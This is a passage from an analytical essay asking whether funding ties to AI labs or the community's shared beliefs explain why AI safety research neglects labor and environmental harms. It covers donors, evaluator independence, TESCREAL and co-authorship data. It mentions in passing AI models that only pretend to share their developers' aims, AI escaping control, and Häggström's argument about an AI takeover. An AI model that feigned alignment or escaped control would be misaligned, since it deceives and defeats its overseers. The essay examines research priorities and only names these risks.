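Safety researchers who don't work at a lab still need funding, and the field's biggest donor was an early investor in Anthropic. If a donor turns down a grant application or never invites one, the paper may never be written, so the donor has no need to block it.

### Biased results and steered agendas

Critics of industry funding often point to medicine, where sponsorship is associated with biased results. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached conclusions favoring the manufacturer more often than other studies did.

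Funders can also influence which questions researchers ask. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the research on this effect in 2018. They found that companies tend to favor topics connected with things they can sell, and that some industries had promoted lines of research that supported their legal and political positions.

Funding could explain why safety researchers rarely study data work or pollution only by influencing which topics they choose. A biased study of labelers' pay would still address the subject, and other researchers could challenge its findings. Evidence that drug trials tend to favor their sponsors, however strong, therefore does little to support the critics' explanation of why safety researchers rarely study these topics.

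The comparison with drug companies is also weaker when the donor is a foundation with no product to sell. Much depends on whether the donor has a financial stake in a lab. A lab that pays for research is spending its own money, and an investor or employee who still owns shares gains if the lab prospers. Someone who has sold their shares and given away the proceeds no longer has a stake in the company, even if the money originally came from it.

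### Coefficient Giving and the Anthropic stake

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his fortune from the company through their foundation, Good Ventures. In October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

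*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about Moskovitz from November 19, the day Anthropic went public. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

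The transfer removed the couple's personal gain but not necessarily the financial link to Anthropic. Unless the shares have been sold, the company's value still affects how much the nonprofit can give away and the prospects of anyone who depends on its grants. Selling the shares would end this link, and is much easier now that they trade publicly.

Open Philanthropy was funding safety research before Anthropic existed, so concern for Anthropic's share price can't explain the field's silence about labor and environmental costs in those years. The stake in Anthropic could still have prolonged the silence, but then work on harm to people should have declined as the conflict of interest grew. In Silva and Oduro's count, the share of safety abstracts that mention such harm hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. This is a crude check, because the count covers every kind of harm to people and many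 of the papers' authors had no connection with the funder.

Moskovitz's public statements also don't suggest that he is protecting an investment. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times, adding that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders far more than better pay for data labelers would. He may have different blind spots from the ones his critics expect, but a simple wish to keep the share price up would not lead him to call for a slowdown.

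Coefficient also has personal ties to the labs. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, once shared a home with its chief executive, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. These ties could affect which grant proposals seem sensible, even to people who own no shares in the labs.

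### Other investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has long given money to safety groups. He too criticizes the companies, and at a 2026 event he expressed concern about a "cutthroat race" among them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The guide also lists the limited influence of investors among the topics of his talk. Investors may have limited influence over a lab, but that does not show how much influence the same person has over a small nonprofit that needs his grant.

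Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, once belonged on this list because it invested $500 million in Anthropic while he was funding safety projects. Mathews and Goldman report that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers. The stake therefore gives nobody in AI safety a reason to protect Anthropic today.

### Anthropic's founders, employees and corporate gifts

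Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer valued these pledges at $5.4 billion per founder, or $37.8 billion in total, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion and a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of it. The total is nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. Anthropic was also letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares.

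By one employee's account, Anthropic matches early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described a non-cash expense in Anthropic's figures for prospective investors as an early sign of the large sums about to reach nonprofits. An employee no longer profits from shares she has irrevocably donated, but like the Moskovitz stake, they tie the charity's budget to Anthropic until someone sells them.

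Anthropic's founders can give away shares without losing their power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. This share goes to a company that the seven founders control. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. A founder could therefore donate nearly all their shares and still have a say in how Anthropic treats its contractors.

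Most of this wealth was still in shares when researchers wrote the conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that critics have counted. It can therefore explain little of why those papers omit labor and environmental costs, except perhaps where researchers hoped for future grants. It could matter much more over the next few years.

The labs also make grants directly. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with Tallinn and other philanthropists, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to fund better ways of testing and attacking models. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would give $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research on the problem (Fortune, 2026). Four months later it committed a 5 percent stake to a "public benefit fund" that may also address labor market issues, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit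 fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At the February valuation, that stake would have been worth $19 billion.

These commitments complicate the idea that a lab will fund only research that makes it look good, because job losses are an awkward subject for a company that sells automation. But job losses are a behavior harm. A fund for the labor market could easily include data workers too.

### The dispute over evaluators

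In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would check a lab's models from inside the company, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The forum asked companies to choose evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the forum's members would struggle to meet that standard.

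Bak-Coleman mapped the connections among labs, donors and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruism funder. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if BP and Shell had similar connections to the groups that checked on them. The essay allows for exceptions, including the Center for Democracy and Technology.

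Bak-Coleman also anticipates the defense that some investors have moved their stakes into charities and some former employees have sold their shares, and replies that the problem is structural and that an evaluator needs the public's trust as well as actual independence. This is persuasive as an argument about trust but incomplete as an argument about what researchers study, since a donor who gains nothing from a lab's success has less reason to avoid subjects that might hurt it. The map shows who is connected to whom, but not whether any evaluator changed a finding or dropped a topic because of those connections.

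METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has the most detailed published defense. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it had generally been stricter in practice and had declined donations to protect its impartiality. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, also covers individual staff. METR writes down the full details of a possible conflict and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

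This is a serious safeguard against a lab buying a favorable report. It is less clear whether it covers a foundation whose endowment includes lab shares, since a foundation is neither a company nor an executive. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because the foundation Good Ventures holds billions of dollars in Anthropic stock and funds METR's supporters. The payroll claim contradicts METR's stated policy, and the figures are unconfirmed. Bass's complaint is also nearly the opposite of the one about data workers, since he thinks the money makes safety groups warn too much about catastrophe.

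Other recipients have different rules. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer asked. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, refuses money from frontier companies and their employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers.

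Stricter rules would make evaluations easier to trust, but even an evaluator with no industry money would miss the labor and environmental harms of production if it tested only finished models. Evaluators embedded in a lab could ask to see its contracts with data vendors, which outsiders rarely can, but checking those contracts would first have to be made part of their job.

### The UN panel

A similar dispute broke out over the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 members, including academics, officials and people from companies and civil society, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". According to the headline, the UN acknowledged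 "conflicts" of interest in response. This acknowledgment matters because the panel's value rests on its independence, but it doesn't mean that any donor influenced the panel's report.

Other observers had already noted that the panel's rules were weak. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in June 2026 that governments had set up the panel without deciding how it would adopt its procedures. At the UN's climate panel, all member states decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. An essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the AI panel had failed to establish its independence from both industry and governments, since member states appoint its members.

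The UN panel's July report does, however, cover environmental implications, while the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, does not. If ties to lab investors kept environmental damage out of such reports, as critics of AI safety would predict, the UN panel should have been the more likely of the two to omit it. The two bodies' different remits probably matter more than their donors.

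Another essay in Tech Policy Press makes the subtler complaint that the panel's definition of AI omits the people and companies who create it. Such a definition could make the harms of producing AI easier to overlook, since it describes a system as learning from data without mentioning who prepared the data. But computer scientists with no industry funding often write such definitions out of habit.

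### Steering without instructions

Some effective altruists argued in 2026 that donors can shape a field without telling anyone what to study. Anthropic's employees share colleagues, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. If many of them independently gave to groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans, those groups would grow, hire more people and train the next generation, while groups that want to halt AI development would grow more slowly. Newcomers learn what counts as safety research by looking at who has jobs. This selection effect can happen even if every donor is sincere and every researcher is free to publish.

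Unlike most versions of the funding argument, this one includes predictions. If it is right, wealth from Anthropic shares should supply more than about 40 percent of the money for safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that have called for binding limits on the labs should grow more slowly than the rest of the field. More funding from governments and from foundations outside effective altruism would weaken the effect.

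Some donors and recipients already expect funding to have something like this influence. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might also have doubted that the group's campaigns would work, so the refusal alone doesn't establish the motive.

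The argument applies less directly to data work or pollution. An Anthropic employee who funds PauseAI US is paying people to oppose her employer's whole business. A study of labelers' wages threatens Anthropic much less, and a donor who passes it over may never have thought of it as AI safety. Both this explanation and a conflict of interest predict that such studies would go unfunded, but they differ on how donors would respond if someone asked them for funding.

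### What applicants ask for and what funders offer

Hardly anyone seems to have asked these funders to support research on data work, mining, energy or water. No safety researcher has publicly complained that Coefficient, Tallinn or a lab turned down such a proposal. None of them is known to have made a safety grant for such a study either, although a small one inside a larger program could easily escape notice.

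The absence of complaints is not reassuring, because funders' best-known calls for technical research were for work on other subjects. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It listed 21 areas, including jailbreaks, interpretability and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. None was about the people or resources needed to make a model. A researcher who wanted to interview data labelers in Nairobi could reasonably have concluded that her project was outside the scope of these calls.

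A call for technical research will attract technical topics, but Open Philanthropy has also funded work on air pollution in South Asia, where it affects hundreds of millions of people. Effective altruists choose causes by asking whether a problem is important, tractable and neglected. On that test, turbine exhaust in Mississippi would rank below smog in northern India even if no donor had invested in a lab. The result is less clear for data work. Few safety researchers study it, and better pay would cost the labs little, so a grantmaker would have to rate it low on importance to reject it.

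The amount of research on production harm is limited by both what researchers propose and what funders accept. In a hypothetical example, a funder receives 1,000 applications, 5 of them on production harm, and accepts a fifth of each kind, so it funds one project on production harm. Accepting every such application would raise that to five, but funding fifty would require many more applicants. A lack of proposals could therefore keep the subject small even if donors had no objection to it. Donors share responsibility for that lack, because applicants study past grants before they decide what to propose.

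One funding round could help distinguish between these explanations. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money "to make their own industry better". They could start by offering a few million dollars in grants for research on data workers' pay and health. The grants would be open to safety researchers and run by people with no shares in a lab. Many good applications would suggest that a lack of funding had been holding the work back. If hardly any safety researchers applied, donors' financial interests would look like a minor part of the explanation.

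## Shared beliefs as an explanation

A grant for research on data workers could go unclaimed because safety researchers don't regard the subject as part of their field, even if no employer forbade the project and no funder turned it down. The researchers would agree with one another, and often with people at the labs, about which problems are worth their time.

### How agreement could lead to silence

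A shared definition of AI safety could lead researchers to overlook the labor and environmental costs of producing AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. They find it appealing but say it is in tension with how people in the field often talk. Even this broad definition can exclude the collapse of a coltan mine or the trauma of a data labeler, because the AI system caused neither. A researcher who had absorbed the definition could pass over both without judging them unimportant.

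A community can also discourage a kind of work by failing to admire it. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the effective altruism forum, argues that this is why the field places too little value on people who start organizations. It says that effective altruists and rationalists (a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking) tend to reward "lone genius" technical work more than coordinating people, and that 80,000 Hours features researchers more often than founders. The post isn't about data workers, but it shows someone inside the field explaining a gap by its culture, as the critics do. By the same logic, a researcher who spent a year interviewing data labelers in Nairobi might win little respect from her colleagues, even if they wished her well.

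### How the community forms its knowledge

In a 2024 study in First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's CITP, where they worked together, describes a companion project on the daily work of people who try to align AI with human values.

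Ahmed and her colleagues began with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, to see who was doing safety work. They traced the history of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas. Then they analyzed four places where the community forms and spreads its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so readers can't tell which of these practices are unique to AI safety.

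Their article opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads forum papers on how to make them safer. Nobody orders her to care about one problem or ignore another.

Any of the four places could keep her from noticing data work. A career guide has to leave out most causes. Forecasts of when AI will surpass people encourage readers to prepare for that date, and a prize for the best answer to one question draws effort away from others. These are inferences from the study, because Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, not why its members neglect a particular harm. Their introduction contrasts AI safety with researchers who emphasize "well-documented, present-day harms", but it doesn't single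 out labor or the environment.

Ahmed said slightly more in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. In her view, the community sees rules on hate speech or copyright as too focused on the present to be as urgent as long-term risks. She mentioned that companies often pay data workers to do red teaming, but did not discuss their working conditions. After the interview, the hosts brought up exploited labeling workers, an example they had found in a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe on the risks that AI safety overlooks, which Ahmed cites.

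Ahmed also told Overthink that most people drawn to the field had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, while some had studied philosophy or physics. This fits the rival explanation that researchers' training, rather than their beliefs, determines what they work on.

### Seven ideologies under one name

Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, also published in First Monday in 2024. They make a more sweeping argument about belief, that a group of seven overlapping ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They call the group TESCREAL, after the initials:

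- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement and flourished in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence.
- Cosmism looks forward to colonizing space and eventually re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism seeks to improve how people reason and make decisions.
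- Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters.

The acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the draft had become unmanageable because describing each leading figure took so many labels. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity, is close to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Torres dates this bundle of ideologies to the late 1980s, before any frontier lab existed.

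Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes why Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as a unit. All seven connect to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Their memberships overlap, and they share a vision of the future as either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout the bundle and note that several billionaires support it.

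Present harms can look minor beside paradise or doom. Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier an acquaintance had come back from an effective altruism conference convinced that AI was the most important problem to work on. The acquaintance gave the expected-value argument that Müller and Spielkamp criticize. With invented numbers, if 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

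10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

or 10 billion, which is more than everyone alive today.

Gebru and Torres discuss production harms more directly than Ahmed and her colleagues do. According to Jaiswal, they describe the environmental harm from very large models, which falls mainly on marginalized groups, and the exploitation of workers. They argue that describing AI as humanlike and presenting AGI as a safety problem both help companies avoid responsibility for such harms. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarizes the charge as using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

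This is mainly an accusation against the people building AGI. It would explain why an executive might like to talk about extinction, but it explains less well why an independent safety researcher doesn't write about data work. Torres connects the two by treating executives and safety researchers as one family. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres regards even the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, as "ultimately familial". In Torres's view, the two sides want much the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

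### Objections to the grouping

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held the rest. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* argues more generally that a critic can discredit any view by grouping it with bad ones.

Critics on the left have also objected. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, have called the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. They argued against the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), where they defended their own futurism.

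The term "conspiracy theory" seems too strong, given how many of the labels fit Bostrom. But Bostrom is a founder, and the labels may not fit people who joined later. Gebru and Torres themselves accept that not everyone working toward AGI shares these worldviews, and Ahmed found that not all her interviewees identified as effective altruists or longtermists.

Brennan concedes that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI is one of the most important technologies. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree constantly but take liberal democracy for granted. This concession helps the critics more than the acronym does, because an unnoticed assumption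 can influence research without anyone giving it as a reason.

Brennan's other main point weakens their case. Someone who believes that AI could drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI whether or not she cares about trillions of future people, since eight billion living people would die. Brennan concludes that the dispute with Torres is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Longtermism could even make people care more about the environment. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which Brennan considers high enough for longtermists to think seriously about temporarily banning airplanes. But AI causes only a small part of the world's emissions, so this argument gives longtermists little reason to study data centers specifically.

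To explain why safety researchers are silent about AI's labor and environmental costs, critics need only show that these researchers expect AI to endanger everyone soon and rarely meet anyone who asks what this expectation leads them to ignore. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the researchers' ideas descend from eugenics, which is the most contested part of the TESCREAL argument.

### Separation between safety and ethics

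Researchers in AI ethics would be the likeliest people to ask. Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. From 102,329 conference papers they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They drew a network in which each point is a researcher with at least two of these papers and each link joins two people who have written together. Their measure of separation, called homophily, is

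links between researchers in the same category / all links.

The result was 83.1 percent. To check whether this could be chance, they shuffled the labels on the same network 1,000 times, and the real figure was significantly higher. They also found that 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The best-connected 1 percent of researchers lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the groups.

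Part of this separation comes from labeling researchers by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, and therefore some keywords, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same category. Someone who uses only safety terms can never have a co-author who uses only ethics terms, because their joint paper would put at least one of them in the category for people who use both. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison with chance makes the groups look more separate than they are.

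Some of the gap is surely real, since the two communities have largely separate conferences and academic departments. But a co-authorship network doesn't show why people chose each other. Researchers might avoid colleagues whose beliefs they reject, but they might equally write with whoever works nearby and never discuss extinction. The communities could also have separated before their beliefs diverged. To find out, someone would have to record what researchers believed before they began to collaborate.

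Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements may contribute to the divide: the distraction charge, and engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system. Yet they conclude that the barriers seem "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", and point to separate venues, departments and sources of funding. They did not test either account.

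More contact with AI ethics researchers might not change much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few ethics papers focus on labor conditions or the environment, so a safety researcher could work with several ethics researchers and never hear about the working conditions of data labelers.

### The debate about insularity

Celia Ford described the social side of this separation in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, writing that the AI safety community built a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" with its own training programs, funders and forums. Joining the AI Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are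 already working with me."

Many of these researchers are also friends, housemates or partners, and they live in the same few cities. Ford's sources generally thought people handled the resulting conflicts in good faith, but she warns that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth. Her example is the enthusiasm for studying the inner workings of models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls this enthusiasm misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

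Ford does not discuss data work or energy. If fashion can draw many researchers to one topic, it could also leave another neglected, but that is an extrapolation. Her article also gives a reason not to blame everything on culture. A former OpenAI employee told her that the company's publication review affects which projects people are willing to start. To outsiders, this caution would look the same as a lack of interest.

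Several of Transformer's readers thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that programs used to recruit mainly among rationalists and effective altruists but now look elsewhere, and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises on LinkedIn. Another noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants, partly to attract traditional academics, and had money for only half the projects it wanted to support. A third reader thought insularity was necessary to get anything done. But someone who runs a safety program agreed with Ford that the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

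Wider recruitment is good evidence that people in the field didn't all start with the same beliefs. It is weaker evidence that their beliefs stay different after they join, because newcomers from LinkedIn can learn the field's priorities in their first course. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* still described a "technical, existential-risk-focused community" that had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition.

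### Reasons and social causes

A safety researcher's belief that extinction is worse than the harms data workers suffer is her own reason for not focusing on those workers. Even with perfect evidence that safety researchers share this belief, critics would have a sociological explanation only if they could also explain why the researchers hold it.

A good test of whether a researcher's social circle explains her belief is whether the circle would have passed it on to her, and kept it alive, even if the evidence had pointed the other way. This is better than asking whether she would believe the same thing if she had different friends and colleagues, because that test also counts well-supported beliefs as products of a social circle. Most people believe that continents move because a teacher told them so, and they might not believe it if they had grown up among people who denied it. Geology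 still isn't a product of its social circle, because geologists would have taught something else if their measurements had come out differently.

This could happen if people adopt the belief to belong. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruist clothing who said they didn't identify with the movement and "just like the community". People who recruit for AI safety have worried that some newcomers accept its importance without having faced strong objections. But Ahmed told Overthink that many skeptics on the fringes of the community became very concerned once they saw what ChatGPT could do. This new evidence seems to have persuaded them after years of exposure to believers had not.

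A group can also preserve a belief by shielding it from criticism. Ahmed complains that prominent figures never have to discuss what the world stands to lose if they are wrong. But the shielding is far from complete. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, written for effective altruists, grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" and argues that newer longtermists such as Ord avoid the same problems. Transformer published Ford's article even though the publication's main funder is at the center of the community she criticized.

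All this evidence is about the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe, but the critics need evidence about a second belief, that safety researchers can therefore leave data workers' problems to others. The first belief doesn't imply the second. Brennan compares doing good to picking apples in an orchard, where it is better to take the easy fruit from many trees than to strip the fullest tree to its top branches. Providing proper counseling for labelers might be one of the easy ways to do good. A researcher could have excellent reasons to fear extinction and still have learned her indifference to labeling work from colleagues who never mention it.

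One sign of such a habit would be that researchers keep a priority after the stated case for it has changed. 80,000 Hours used to recommend AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, and Ahmed replies that the field now has plenty of money. A researcher who still gives neglect as her reason should be able to say what remains neglected. If she can, and would switch subjects if she couldn't, that reason explains her choice. If she has never considered the question, the influence of the people around her is a better explanation. Neither explanation would settle whether extinction is the more important problem, since people can learn true beliefs from their friends.

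### The priority argument

The main alternative explanation is that safety researchers focus on catastrophic risk because of an argument about priorities, not because of their ties to labs. The argument compares problems by scale, neglect and tractability. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing, while production harms affect far fewer people and may be repairable. Labor scholars, unions, environmental scientists and journalists already investigate production harms, but few people have the skills to study how an advanced AI system might escape control. A machine learning specialist can also do more about a model's behavior than about wages in Nairobi or air permits in Mississippi, so her next year of work would do more good if it went to catastrophic risk. She could accept this argument without working for a lab, taking its money or knowing anyone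 who does. If any step turned out to be false, she would have to reconsider her choice of subject.

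## How safety researchers have answered

Safety researchers have mostly responded to the broader charge that fear of advanced AI serves the companies building it. Their replies are therefore about extinction, hype and motives far more often than about wages, mines or power plants. The main exception is Andy Masley, an effective altruist who has written at length about water. Safety researchers could answer complaints about data workers with the priority argument, but few have done so in public, because few critics have put the complaint to them in that form, and none of the prominent replies covers what data workers earn.

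### Motives and the reality of the risk

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an entry titled *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer "No." They write that chief executives may talk about danger to attract money or to look responsible, but that such motives "don’t bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". They argue that people have to study AI to find out whether it is dangerous. They concede that the motives matter a little when judging how far to trust the executives.

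Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, replies in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that people worried about AI before these companies existed. In 2009 Grace went to stay with people who had this worry, when there were about twenty of them in the South Bay area of California. One person had already urged Grace to put AI ahead of earlier causes such as climate change. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

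Grace's account is good evidence that no lab invented the belief in AI risk, but weak evidence about what labs do with that belief now. One of Grace's readers made this distinction, answering "Obviously not" to whether AI risk was "invented" for hype, but "I can't immediately say no!" to whether it is being "used" for that. The account also partly supports the critics, because almost everyone in Grace's household worked on AI risk by 2020, so the belief may have spread among housemates even if it is older than every lab.

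In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) treats whether the risk of an AI takeover is real as a core issue in the quarrel between the two fields. He argues that people can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that this may happen soon, and that the machine may have goals very different from ours unless its makers take great care. He complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain which step is wrong. He mentions energy use and carbon emissions once, in a list of subjects that AI ethics covers.

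### The genetic fallacy

Yudkowsky, Soares and Häggström are right that rejecting a view because of its origin is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but houses do burn down. Likewise, even if every safety researcher depended on lab money, that would not show that a superintelligent machine would be harmless.

But the claim about labor and the environment doesn't have to take that form. Suppose the alarm company pays for a great deal of research on fires and none on the workers who assemble its alarms. A critic who blames the company's money for this gap can accept every finding about fires. The critic is explaining why research is missing rather than disputing a belief, and the explanation is wrong only if something else caused the gap.

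*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* makes a similar distinction in discussing an open letter that asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to AI companies. The essay is by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no money from the industry. The philosopher agrees that funding can't make a sound argument unsound, but says philosophers with ties "may raise some questions while neglecting others that are just as important". A company could fund only sincere people whose every article is sound and still skew the literature as a whole. Critics of AI safety's ties to labs describe the same mechanism, though the philosopher thinks AI's environmental harms are overblown. The essay shows how funding could lead researchers to neglect a topic, but doesn't show that it caused AI safety researchers to neglect labor and environmental costs.

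Whether the extinction risk is real matters indirectly. If the case that AI could cause extinction is strong, a safety researcher has a good reason to spend her time on it, and her ties to frontier labs are not the only possible explanation for her leaving out labor and environmental costs. If the case were plainly weak, critics could fairly ask what else kept her working on it. But people can have a good reason to do something and still do it for a different one, so even a complete answer to Häggström's question would not establish why she leaves those costs out.

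The source of a claim also matters when people have to take it on trust. A voter who can't judge the technical arguments may reasonably give less weight to an expert who owns shares in a lab, even though the shares don't make the expert's claim false. This is why evaluators such as METR publish rules on conflicts of interest.

### Where critics slide into refutation

Some critics go from explaining why people hold a belief to rejecting it. Gebru's essay for Wired traces the funding behind AI safety and ends by dismissing "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few". Whether the apocalypse could happen doesn't depend on who imagined it, and the essay gives no other argument that it couldn't.

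Häggström finds a similar argument in Torres. Because AI safety and accelerationism share roots in the TESCREAL movements, Torres distrusts even the safety researchers who want to slow AI down, and expects them to join the race to build it once they think they can control it. Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology". A group's history is some guide to what it will do next, so Torres's prediction is not a fallacy, though it would be a fallacy for Torres to use the same history to argue that advanced AI is safe.

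Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the rest of the sentence, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently.

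When the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, he came closer to separating whether a concern is valid from whether it is useful to someone. Techdirt quotes him as writing that the letter raised "valid long-term concerns" that people had "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". He wasn't entirely consistent, since he also called some of the letter's questions "nonsense".

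Defenders of AI safety make the opposite mistake when they answer the charge that the field neglects labor and environmental costs by arguing that its fear of extinction is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to someone who thinks extinction is a marketing story, but no reply to someone who shares their fear and wonders why so few safety researchers have asked who labels the data.

### Safety advocates against the labs

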